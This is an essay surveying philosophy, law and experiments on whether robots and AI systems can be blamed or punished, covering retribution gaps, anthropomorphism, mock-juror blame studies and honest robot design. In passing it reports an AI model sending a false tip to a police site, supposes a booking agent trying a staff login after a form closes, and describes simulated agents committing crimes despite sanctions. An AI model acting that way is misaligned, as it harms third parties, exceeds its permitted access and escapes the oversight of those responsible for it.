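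Sparrow doubts that anyone could fairly face the charge. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and if it learns from experience, they cannot predict or control everything it does. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sent the aircraft is a better candidate, since officers answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks that the more the aircraft really chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. He rules out the aircraft because nobody could punish it. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to fairly blame a responsibility gap, a term that goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias.

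The argument about the officer is open to question, because someone who launches a weapon knowing that she cannot predict what it will do can be held responsible for that choice. Sparrow could reply that taking a risk is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners, so even if she deserves some punishment, it would be less than the killing seems to warrant.

This shortfall is central to *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, in which Danaher discusses everyday machines such as self-driving cars. He thinks the law can compensate victims fairly easily, by making manufacturers pay whether or not they were at fault, or by setting up an insurance fund. Retribution is harder because it means punishing people as much as they deserve, and a manufacturer who neither intended the harm nor was reckless or grossly negligent does not deserve punishment. Yet people who suffer harm tend to look for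 a culprit, and there is a retribution gap when they want to punish but find no fitting target.

Danaher accepts that this gap is not an injustice by retributivist standards, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. But he worries that people who cannot satisfy their wish to punish may make a scapegoat of an engineer or lose faith in the courts. One remedy would be to announce in advance that senior managers will answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher illustrates the danger of this with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them.

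### How much people want to punish machines

The retribution gap matters only if people want to punish someone or something when a machine does harm. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,315 people in the United States. Each read a story, set in medicine or war, in which a human, a robot or an AI program without a body did harm, either under supervision or alone. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, the average punishment rating was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.54, against 1.92 for the humans).

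Before reading the story, participants who would be judging a machine answered five general questions on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Question about AI systems and robots | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| Would punishing them achieve retribution? | −0.89 |
| Would it deter them from future offences? | −0.75 |
| Would it reform them? | 0.55 |
| Should they hold assets? | −0.96 |
| Should they have some physical independence? | −0.55 |

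Lima and colleagues asked about assets because civil law would require a machine to compensate its victims, which it cannot do if it owns nothing. They asked about independence because it is hard to imagine a criminal punishment for something without it. They conclude that people want to punish machines but doubt that punishment would work, and refuse to grant machines the assets and independence that would make it possible.

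The averages exaggerate this contradiction, because the people who wanted punishment were not always the ones who doubted it would work. Participants who expected punishment to deter machines wanted more of it (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who expected it to achieve retribution (0.28). But both correlations are modest, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machines whatever they thought it would achieve. Some may have hoped to deter manufacturers, which the question about deterrence did not cover. Belief that punishment would lead to reform had no correlation with the wish to punish (−0.02), although Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be what people want.

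In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) showed 108 Americans videos of a NAO robot that said it had faced the dilemma in Malle and Scheutz's train story and had let the four miners die. In half of the cases, it added that it felt guilty and ashamed. Participants rated how much punishment and blame the robot deserved on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were 2.64 for punishment and 3.13 for blame. In a second online study, with 106 Dutch people, the averages were 2.18 for punishment and 2.59 for blame.

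Participants blamed the robot more than they wanted to punish it, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The title is based on the finding that how much of a mind people saw in the robot helped to predict their ratings for punishment, but not for blame. This may help to explain who punishes more, but not whether people prefer punishment to blame.

In a third study, 106 people met the robot in a laboratory. Lee and colleagues conclude that these participants were unwilling to blame or punish it, but they don't report the average ratings for either. Their evidence is that perceived agency and experience did not predict the ratings, which could be true whether the ratings were high or low. Punishment ratings also rose with participants' anger (a correlation of 0.35) and disgust (0.40), so some participants must have chosen more than the minimum. We therefore don't know whether meeting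 a robot makes people less willing to punish it.

People may also punish a machine at their own expense. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a joint fund. Participants were willing to give up some of their own money if the computer also got less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. This is better evidence of a wish to punish than a rating, because punishing the computer cost them money. Their later recognition also suggests that the wish may disappear after brief reflection.

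### Whether a robot can get what it deserves

Suppose a delivery robot cuts across a cycle path to save forty seconds, hits a cyclist and breaks his leg. A court could order the robot's owner to delete or retrain its software, or to lock the robot in a depot for six months. If the robot had money, the court could also fine it.

Sparrow thinks that punishment can give a robot what it deserves only if the robot suffers, and in a way that moves us. If we punished it and then learned that another robot had hit Omar, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first one and owed it something. Few people would feel this about a robot in a depot. Prison takes a person away from family, work and plans, but this robot already stands in a depot every night. A fine would take money it had no wish to spend, and deletion would end a life only if it had one. Retraining might make it better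 at its job. Sparrow adds that a robot that could suffer in the right way would matter as much as a human soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

The philosopher Zac Cogley replies to Sparrow in The Gradient. He concedes that punishment, strictly speaking, has to harm its target, but he proposes a similar response that doesn't, which is to disable or destroy a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He then asks why pain matters when we punish people. If it matters because guilt teaches offenders to behave better, he argues, a robot that can learn without pain is no worse a target. If it matters because we enjoy hurting wrongdoers, he thinks we should be ashamed of wanting to hurt them.

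This leaves out retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if nobody enjoys it or learns from it. Cogley's substitute would not satisfy them, so his reply will mainly persuade people who already think punishment should do some good.

### Deterring a machine

A penalty deters an agent that can foresee it, prefers to avoid it and can act accordingly. Deterrence does not obviously require feelings. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the objection that AI agents have no fears or desires by pointing out that they pursue goals, meaning that their behaviour tends to bring about particular results. If the delivery robot plans its work to deliver as many parcels as possible, and predicts that hitting a cyclist will mean six months in a depot, it has a reason to avoid hitting cyclists.

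The same reasoning would allow it to take the shortcut whenever nobody could identify it afterwards. Its designers could do better by making it treat an injury as bad in itself, which would work with or without witnesses. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly argues for designing AI agents to accept the law as a guide to conduct, since they would then comply even without sanctions. It also expresses doubt that threats will deter agents whose motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies.

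A fine could deter the robot only if the robot had money that was useful for its goals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance, modelled on the *peculium*, a fund in Roman law that also capped the owner's liability. Omar would be sure of some compensation, but a similar cap could leave him without full compensation if his injury cost more than the fund contained. Participants in Lima and colleagues' study were more opposed to letting machines hold assets than to giving them physical independence.

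*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which sanctions did not deter crime. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. However, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this figure is weak evidence about the others. The paper suggests that such agents act on their prompts (their written instructions), and that a sanction may not change their behaviour if it leaves the prompt unchanged.

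Punishing the robot might instead deter people. According to Ungless and colleagues, the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that it could discourage others from developing similar products. But it would do so only by costing those people something, such as the price of a deleted robot, and a court could impose that cost on the company directly.

### Reform and repair

Lima and colleagues' participants were right that machines can improve. Retraining could teach the delivery robot to give way to cyclists, but keeping it in a depot for six months would not. Deletion would remove the danger without reforming the robot.

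Retraining a robot that has hit someone looks more like repair than punishment. If testers had found the fault before the robot hit anyone, the company would have retrained it in the same way, and nobody would have called it punishment. Researchers sometimes use the word "punishment" for training a machine by deducting points or draining its power, but that kind of training can correct any unwanted behaviour, including a clumsy turn that wrongs nobody.

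Cogley proposes building robots in which punishment triggers "machine guilt", which then corrects their behaviour. He admits that designers could leave out the punishment and have the robot correct itself as soon as someone tells it what it did wrong. This seems better for reform, because the robot would learn just as much and could return to work sooner.

### One program in a thousand bodies

Suppose the company runs a thousand delivery robots on the same software, and any of them would have taken the same shortcut. If the court locks up the one that hit Omar, the other 999 will go on cutting across cycle paths. If it orders the company to retrain them all, cyclists will be much safer, but 999 of them have hurt nobody. We would not imprison a man's identical twin just because the twin would have done the same thing. Retraining the other robots doesn't seem unfair in this way, probably because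 we think of it as repair.

A safety inspector would concentrate on the shared software, because it will cause the next accident. A retributivist needs to find whoever did the deed, and it is hard to say whether that was the body on the cycle path, the copy of the software running in it, or the program that all thousand robots share. This might be easier to answer if each robot kept learning on its own route, because the one that hit Omar might then have picked up the habit by itself, which would give some reason to single it out.

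Copying also makes it easy to escape a penalty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that if a court punishes an AI agent under one identity, someone can create a new instance with another identity to commit the same crime. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to a company that closes and reopens under a new name to avoid its debts. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal entity for AI systems, the A-corp, to help the law identify them. An A-corp could help Omar work out whom to sue, but it would not settle which of the thousand robots deserved to suffer.

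### Condemnation and virtual punishment

A conviction could also declare publicly that the robot should not have put Omar at risk to save forty seconds. *Robot Criminals* argues that society could fittingly label a robot a criminal if it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. The label would condemn the robot's conduct and might relieve the victim's distress. Any humans at fault would remain liable.

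Deleting a robot's software, fining it or confining it could express condemnation if a judge explained why. A routine software update would not, even if it made the robot safer. The robot would not have to suffer, but it would have to understand the condemnation if this was meant to reach the robot and not just the public. However, a court could also publicly call the robot's conduct unacceptable without convicting it, much as an accident inquiry can criticise a design.

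Coeckelbergh holds that virtual responsibility should lead to virtual punishment, if it leads to any. An example might be a mock trial that ends with the robot in a locked display case. The proposal is modest for robots, because nobody would need to show that the robot could suffer. But he applies the same principle to people, which seems to rule out real prison sentences.

Even a pretend punishment might affect how people treat one another. Ungless and colleagues note that many voice assistants have female personas, and that unjustified or cruel punishment of them could reinforce attitudes that enable violence against women. They also describe an experiment in which people hesitated to switch off a social robot only when it objected. A public punishment in which a humanlike robot begged for mercy could upset people or make them more callous, even if everyone knew that the robot felt nothing.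 Deleting a file would be much less likely to have these effects, but it would also be a much weaker condemnation.

### What might satisfy the victim

Omar may not care about any theory of punishment and may just want the robot punished. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan defends punishing robots partly for the sake of victims. She argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. If she is right, fining the company might leave Omar angry.

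Punishing a robot might not satisfy its victim. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, report experiments in which people punished machines for wrongdoing but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than when the wrongdoer was human. This weakens Mulligan's case but doesn't refute it, because some satisfaction may still be better than none. Victims may have no human wrongdoer to punish, so a fairer test would compare punishing the robot with punishing the company that made it.

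Ungless and colleagues use the term "satisfaction gap" for cases in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They say researchers know very little about which punishments people would accept. For example, people may not regard deletion as a punishment, since they do not see switching a machine off as harmful in itself. Ungless and colleagues want studies that vary the seriousness of the harm and compare what people say on reflection with what they do on impulse.

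Satisfaction is also a weak justification by itself. A court should refuse to jail an innocent mechanic even if doing so would make Omar feel better. This objection doesn't apply to punishing a robot that cannot suffer, because that wrongs nobody, but the punishment may still cost other people money.

### The legal costs

Abbott and Sarch think the drawbacks of punishing AI are too great, although they accept that it could express condemnation. They worry, among other things, that if the state holds AI systems accountable, people will come to think of them as more humanlike and more capable than they are. They propose that the law instead name a "responsible person" for each system, who would be liable for its crimes. Bryson and colleagues (2017) also argue that the drawbacks of making AI systems legal persons outweigh the benefits, partly because companies could use the systems to avoid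 liability. They add that the usual means of holding a legal person to account, from apologies to jail, might not work on a machine.

Other legal scholars are more willing to adapt existing penalties. Gabriel Hallevy points out that courts already punish companies, and suggests deletion in place of execution and work for the public good in place of community service. But *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts convicting a company still rely on a guilty human whose intent they can attribute to the company. Danaher adds that fines for companies often leave people dissatisfied. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer.

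Naming a responsible person would give the court someone it could punish, but that person might not deserve it. After an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company and charged the human safety driver. *Operational Agency* warns that liability may fall on the nearest human regardless of how much control they had. A responsible person who knew the risks and accepted the job for a high salary would have less reason to complain, but they might still serve a sentence for something they could not have prevented.

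### Pigs, locusts and a cockerel

Medieval courts executed pigs for murder, found locusts guilty of destroying crops, and sentenced a cockerel to death for laying an egg. This suggests that people can punish something without believing it has a guilty mind, since it is hard to imagine what a locust would have to intend to be guilty. The evidence is not conclusive, because some people at the time may have believed that the animals were wicked or possessed by demons.

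The legal historian Alan Watson explains animal trials without relying on such beliefs. In Ungless and colleagues' summary, he argues that treating animals as defendants was a legal fiction that judges used only when they had no other satisfactory option. A village that had lost its harvest to locusts, for example, had no one to sue, so it might put the locusts on trial. If he is right, the retribution gap existed long before robots.

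Criminal law has since moved towards requiring personal fault. An essay in the European Review of Books calls this principle "a victory of rationality" over the part of us that cannot let go of blame. The animal trials show that people can punish without meeting that standard, but not that they were right to do so. A farmer could have slaughtered the pig without a trial, and that would also have stopped it from attacking another child, just as switching off a dangerous robot prevents another accident.

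## Mistaking a mechanism for a mind

A medieval court that executed a pig for murder was right if it thought the pig had a mind, because pigs feel pain and go after what they want. But if it took the charge literally, it wrongly assumed that the pig understood murder. People often object to blaming robots on the less precise ground that a robot is only a mechanism. Brains are mechanisms too, so this alone doesn't show that robots can't be blamed.

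The objection is stronger as a claim about evidence. Someone sees a cue, such as a robot's bowed head, and infers a capacity, such as remorse, even though the robot would have shown the same cue without that capacity.

### A robot that hangs its head

In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Placani (2024) describes anthropomorphism as a fallacy that takes two forms. The first is a factual error, attributing a human quality to something that lacks it, as in "My car is angry at me". The second is an inferential error, attributing a human quality without enough evidence, as in her example of someone who thinks a robot is friendly because it waved. She accepts that a non-human could have human qualities, so only mistaken or unsupported attributions are fallacies in her sense.

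Suppose a hospital robot carrying linen runs over a patient's foot. It stops, lowers its head, dims its eyes and says quietly that it is sorry. The patient, Irene, concludes that it feels remorse. But its designers wrote this routine and connected it to the sensor on the front bumper. If the robot feels nothing, Irene has made both errors, because her conclusion is false and the apology doesn't support it. If some other part of the robot did feel remorse, but the routine neither detected nor expressed it, her conclusion is true and she has made only the inferential error.

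An engineer could show Irene the flaw in her inference by pushing a pillow against the robot's bumper. If the robot hangs its head for the pillow too, the gesture is no better evidence of remorse than the robot receptionist's automatic apology.

Placani notes that some accounts of moral agency require a capacity for remorse and concern for others, so a bowed head that suggests remorse could make the robot look like a fitting target of blame. The gesture could also make Irene blame the robot less, since people tend to go easier on someone who is sorry. Placani says that anthropomorphism distorts how people reach a moral judgement, but not necessarily the judgement itself. For example, Irene may decide not to complain because the robot seemed upset. That decision may be right because the bump was harmless, but the robot's manner was a poor reason for it.

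Placani also makes the much stronger claim that nobody could plausibly attribute beliefs or desires to current AI, so every attribution of humanlike agency to it is a mistake. Her account of the fallacy doesn't establish this. Philosophers disagree about whether current systems act for reasons. Someone who read a robot's records, reran its decisions and concluded that it plans might be wrong, but she would not have committed the fallacy, because her conclusion would not rest on humanlike gestures such as a wave or a bowed head.

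How safe it is to infer a mind from a cue also depends on what else can produce that cue. Descartes thought that the ability to use words suitably in endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. This was a good rule for centuries because only people could use words this way, but language models can now do so across a wide range of subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, and calls it linguistic pareidolia. The comparison is a little unfair to users, because until recently nearly every fluent conversation partner did have a mind.

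The robot's design also contributed to Irene's mistake. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) use "anthropomorphism" only for what the observer does, and "anthropomimesis" for what developers do when they build humanlike features into a robot. Irene anthropomorphised a robot whose developers had already engaged in anthropomimesis by giving it the bowed head.

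### Whether the company gets less of the blame

In 2020, Stanford's medical centre put only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians on the list for its first Covid-19 vaccine doses, but included some administrators and remote workers. The centre's leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Placani worries that people who see a machine as responsible will overlook its owners and developers. The protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but they also held the leaders responsible, and some carried signs saying that they did not trust "them".

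Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used this case and four others in experiments on whether seeing a mind in an AI shifts blame. In the first study, 180 people each read three stories in which an AI did something wrong, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They rated from 1 to 7 how much of a mind the AI had, then divided 100 percent of the responsibility between the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind, participants assigned 3.8 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3.0 fewer to the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly.

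The second study, with 163 people, varied how the stories described the AI. One version called it just a program, while the other presented it as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Participants saw somewhat more of a mind in Tay (3.03 against 2.31) and blamed it about two thirds of a point more on a seven-point scale. This time they rated each party separately, and they did not blame any of the humans or organisations significantly less. If anything, they blamed them slightly more.

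In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and Joo again asked them to divide 100 percent of the responsibility. Those who read that the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions" gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. The evidence for both differences is weak, because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. The p-values were 0.04 and 0.045. Ordinary two-tailed tests would have doubled them, and neither result would have been significant.

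The company's share of the blame fell only when the shares had to add up to 100. Under that rule, someone else's share has to fall if the AI's rises, so Joo's first and third studies mainly show whose share falls. The second study, which didn't use that rule, is better evidence of what people think, and it found no sign that they excused the company. In all three studies, even an AI with a name and hobbies got less blame than the humans and organisations.

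### What happens when the AI cannot be at fault

Making people divide a fixed total of fault is sometimes realistic, because American juries in injury cases often have to assign it by percentages. They cannot assign any to an AI system, which is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with the AI's share when they learn this. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and taught them the legal meaning of fault. Each juror judged two of four cases (a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data). Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. After learning that the AI could not bear fault, they divided it again among the other three.

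Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once. One juror put the AI's fault at 65 percent for deleting a company's data without asking. That juror would not separately blame the firm that had deployed the AI, because the firm "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another faulted the AI for the deletion but pointed out that it could delete files only if its deployer's settings allowed it to.

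Three jurors happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way at first, but each then treated the AI's 15 percent share differently.

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First division, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second division, first juror | 10 | 55 | 35 | none allowed |
| Second division, second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 | none allowed |
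| Second division, third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 | none allowed |

The first juror assigned all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. The second divided it among the company, the user and the victim in roughly the same proportions as before. The third reduced the company's share and moved the difference, along with the AI's share, to the victim and the user. Many American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's percentage of fault. On a loss of $100,000, the victim could recover up to $90,000 under the first juror's division and up to $75,000 under the third's.

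Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage, and how common it is depends on what the jurors should have done with the AI's share. If the company should answer for all of its AI's fault, as employers usually do for their employees, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 percent). If the AI's share should be spread in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The first figure includes the second juror, who only rescaled the numbers, so the lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards the victim or the user. Some of those 26 changes may still be ordinary inconsistency between two attempts at the same hard question.

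These jurors may not have mistaken a mechanism for a mind. At the end, they rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. Jurors who saw more agency or experience in those systems assigned the AI barely more fault (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, both compatible with no relationship). The ratings were about everyday AI, not the systems in the stories, so they could have missed a connection. But a juror can apply the law's test of reasonable care to an AI without assuming it has an inner life, and some jurors did. If that is how jurors assign fault, correcting their beliefs about machine minds would not stop them from shifting blame to the AI.

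Nguyen and colleagues instead suggest changing the law so that, where a company or a user has deployed or used AI carelessly, the victim could collect everything owed from either of them, whatever their percentages of the fault. This would help a victim whose jury put most of the fault on a user with no money. It would not help the victim in the third juror's case, because courts would still deduct the victim's own 25 percent first.

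### When the human colleague gets more of the blame

Other experiments seem to show blame shifting in the opposite direction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Each used a story about a two-member team that approves bank loans. An audit finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story doesn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between a human employee, whose role they took in some studies, and a teammate, who was either another human or an AI system.

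In every study, participants gave the employee more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI rather than a human, by between 7 and about 14 points. In the first study, people took 48 points on themselves when they imagined working with an AI and 41 when they imagined a human colleague. This is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame. Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI as tightly limited by its role and instructions, and the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. In the second study, the difference in how autonomous the two teammates seemed accounted statistically for about 44 percent of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after they had assigned the responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The fourth study found no sign that the amount of mind people saw in the AI explained the effect.

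These results are compatible with Joo's. Joo compared an AI that seemed to have more of a mind with one that seemed to have less, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person. People can blame an AI more when it seems more humanlike and still blame it less than they would blame a person. In the first bank study, participants even assigned the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

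But the employee is not necessarily the right person to blame. The slider had no option for blaming the bank, which chose the system, or the firm that built it. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for an automated system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Someone who sees the AI as only a tool may blame the loan officer, and the bank may escape blame just as it would if everyone blamed the AI.

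### An airline's chatbot and a false police tip

Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after a grandmother's death in 2022, and it suggested that customers could apply for the bereavement discount after booking. This was wrong, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure. According to the tribunal, quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability*, the airline also argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

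Moffatt could rely on the chatbot without thinking it had a mind, just as people rely on printed timetables. The company, not Moffatt, suggested in its defence that the chatbot might be responsible for itself. Teaching the public that chatbots have no minds would not have prevented this defence, which failed because of a clear rule that companies are responsible for what their websites tell customers.

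The second case involves an action as well as words. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Their criticism applies to the people who were supposed to be watching the model, and it would be fair whether or not the model understood what a murder investigation is.

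It is still accurate to say that the model sent the tip. Nobody at Anthropic wrote or intended it, and an account of only the company's actions would omit the event its staff needed to notice. The airline's chatbot only displayed a wrong answer, which the airline could have found by checking it against its own policy. But to catch a system that does unexpected things on other people's websites, its owner has to ask what the system is trying to do.

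### Refusing to see what is there

People can also go wrong by denying a machine capacities that it has. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, seeks a position between "naïve instrumentalism", which treats robots as nothing but tools, and "uncritical posthumanism", which too readily welcomes them as fellow beings. Naïve instrumentalism can be a mistake, but people easily overlook this because it often passes for common sense.

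Mistakes about agency make a system harder to predict. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends describing them in terms of goals. Someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of its run can predict the second half far better than someone who doesn't. Suppose an agent told to book a table finds the restaurant's form closed and tries the staff login instead. An engineer who sees that the agent is still pursuing the booking will expect it to try the telephone next, whereas one who attributes this to a random fault will fix the login page.

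This kind of agency gives little support to blame. *Trilemma* makes no claim about mental states, and it concedes that even an agent's written reasoning often leaves unclear whether it acted intentionally. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but cannot properly be said to have intentions or responsibility. The term is useful as a warning that the system may do something unexpected, but calling it a tool assumes that it is not responsible, which is the question in dispute. If a future system did meet the conditions for responsibility, the name would give people a reason not to check.

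A mistake about feelings could be far worse, because the machine would be the victim. Some decades from now, a robot might really suffer when its joints overheat. If it cried out, its owner might ignore it because his children's toys had made the same noise for years without feeling anything. A product that fakes a feeling therefore makes it easier both to see feelings where there are none and to miss them where they exist.

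Freire and colleagues report that there is currently no independent evidence that any machine is conscious, and they think the best working assumption is that existing machines are not. That is reasonable for now, provided that people keep checking it. Someone who holds that no machine could ever feel anything, because it is a machine, makes the same mistake about mechanisms in the other direction.

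### The price of each mistake

The psychologist Justin Barrett has argued that people see agents too readily because this was once the safer mistake. Mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator wasted a few moments, but failing to recognise a predator could be fatal. A similar rule still works for getting out of a robot's way. A nurse who steps aside because she thinks the linen robot "wants" to turn left loses only a second if she is wrong.

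The rule works badly for blame, because a false alarm may harm someone else. In the leaked manuscript case, the third juror's second division would have left the victim, who lost $100,000, $15,000 worse off than the first juror's. Whether or not jurors like this one saw a mind in the AI, they began by assigning it a share of the fault, for which no court could collect damages. A miss can also do harm. If a machine really were at fault and people refused to consider it, they would have to assign its share to someone else, and the bank studies suggest that the nearest employee would be a likely choice. No existing system clearly meets the conditions of responsibility, so false alarms are the more pressing problem at present.

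Caring for a machine that feels nothing is often harmless, as when a child strokes a robot dog. But it can also do harm. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 582 posts about mental health by users of Replika, the companion chatbot. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs and occasionally put them before their own. We can't tell from the posts how common this is, because people chose to write them. Failing to recognise that a machine suffers might do much more harm than being kind to one that feels nothing, especially if a company had made a million copies of it. How much weight this possibility deserves depends on how likely it is, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

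A person can decide separately whether to blame a robot and whether to treat it with care. Irene could refuse to kick the linen robot while sending her complaint to the hospital.

### Designing honest machines

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski and her colleagues proposed a principle of honest anthropomorphism, under which robots could have humanlike features as long as those features do not mislead people about what the robots can do. If a household robot closes its eyes, for example, its owner will think it has stopped watching, so it should not keep recording through a camera in its chest.

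The principle works well for eyes because an engineer can check whether a camera is on. It is harder to apply to the linen robot's bowed head. The designers could make the robot bow only after it has recorded the collision and changed its route, so that the bow reliably meant "I will do this differently." The bow would then pass the pillow test if the robot could tell a pillow from a foot. But Irene would probably still see remorse in it, and the robot might have none. A plain light that meant "error recorded" would give her the same information with less risk of misleading her.

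*The Precautionary Approach to AI* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, argues for machines that are less human and more honest, but expects the most powerful technology companies to make their products as humanlike as they can. It suggests that one of the few things holding them back may be the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) proposes using this unease. Its proposals for chatbot interfaces range from transparent ones that show how the system works to deliberately uncanny ones that make users uncomfortable. A chatbot that unsettled people might well keep them alert, but few would choose it if a pleasant one were available.

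Laws have mostly relied on disclosure. According to Freire and colleagues, New York requires companion chatbots to tell users at the start that they are not human, and to repeat this every three hours of continued use. This protects people who would otherwise take a chatbot for a person, but it does little for Irene, who knew she was looking at a robot. Teaching people how the technology works does not reliably help either. In one study that Freire and colleagues describe, students who spent a week learning to program the voice assistant Alexa ended up thinking it more intelligent and feeling closer to it.

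Some writers would change the language instead. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* objects to laws in which tools "make" decisions, because the wording can hide the people who built and deployed them. This is good advice for statutes, which can name the company that must answer, but it is less good as a general rule. Freire and colleagues suggest writing that an assistant "processes" a question rather than "understands" it, but a police officer told that a model only processes text would be unlikely to expect it to send in a tip. Small changes of wording may not matter much anyway. In one experiment, a system that called itself "I" did not seem more human overall than one that called itself "the system".

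The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed two rules that also guard against mistaking a mind for a mechanism. Developers should avoid making machines whose moral standing is radically unclear, and they should design each machine to prompt emotional reactions that suit its moral standing. The second rule excludes both a robot that whimpers but feels nothing and one that suffers but looks like an ordinary object. Freire and colleagues object that designers can follow this rule only if they already know what the machine is. They add that anyone trying to build a clearly conscious machine would probably have to first build machines whose standing is unclear, which the first rule forbids.

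Both rules would still prohibit some designs now. A company might find apologetic robots troublesome and train them to insist that they have no feelings. Such a robot would deny having feelings whether or not it had them, so Irene could learn no more from the denial than from the bowed head.
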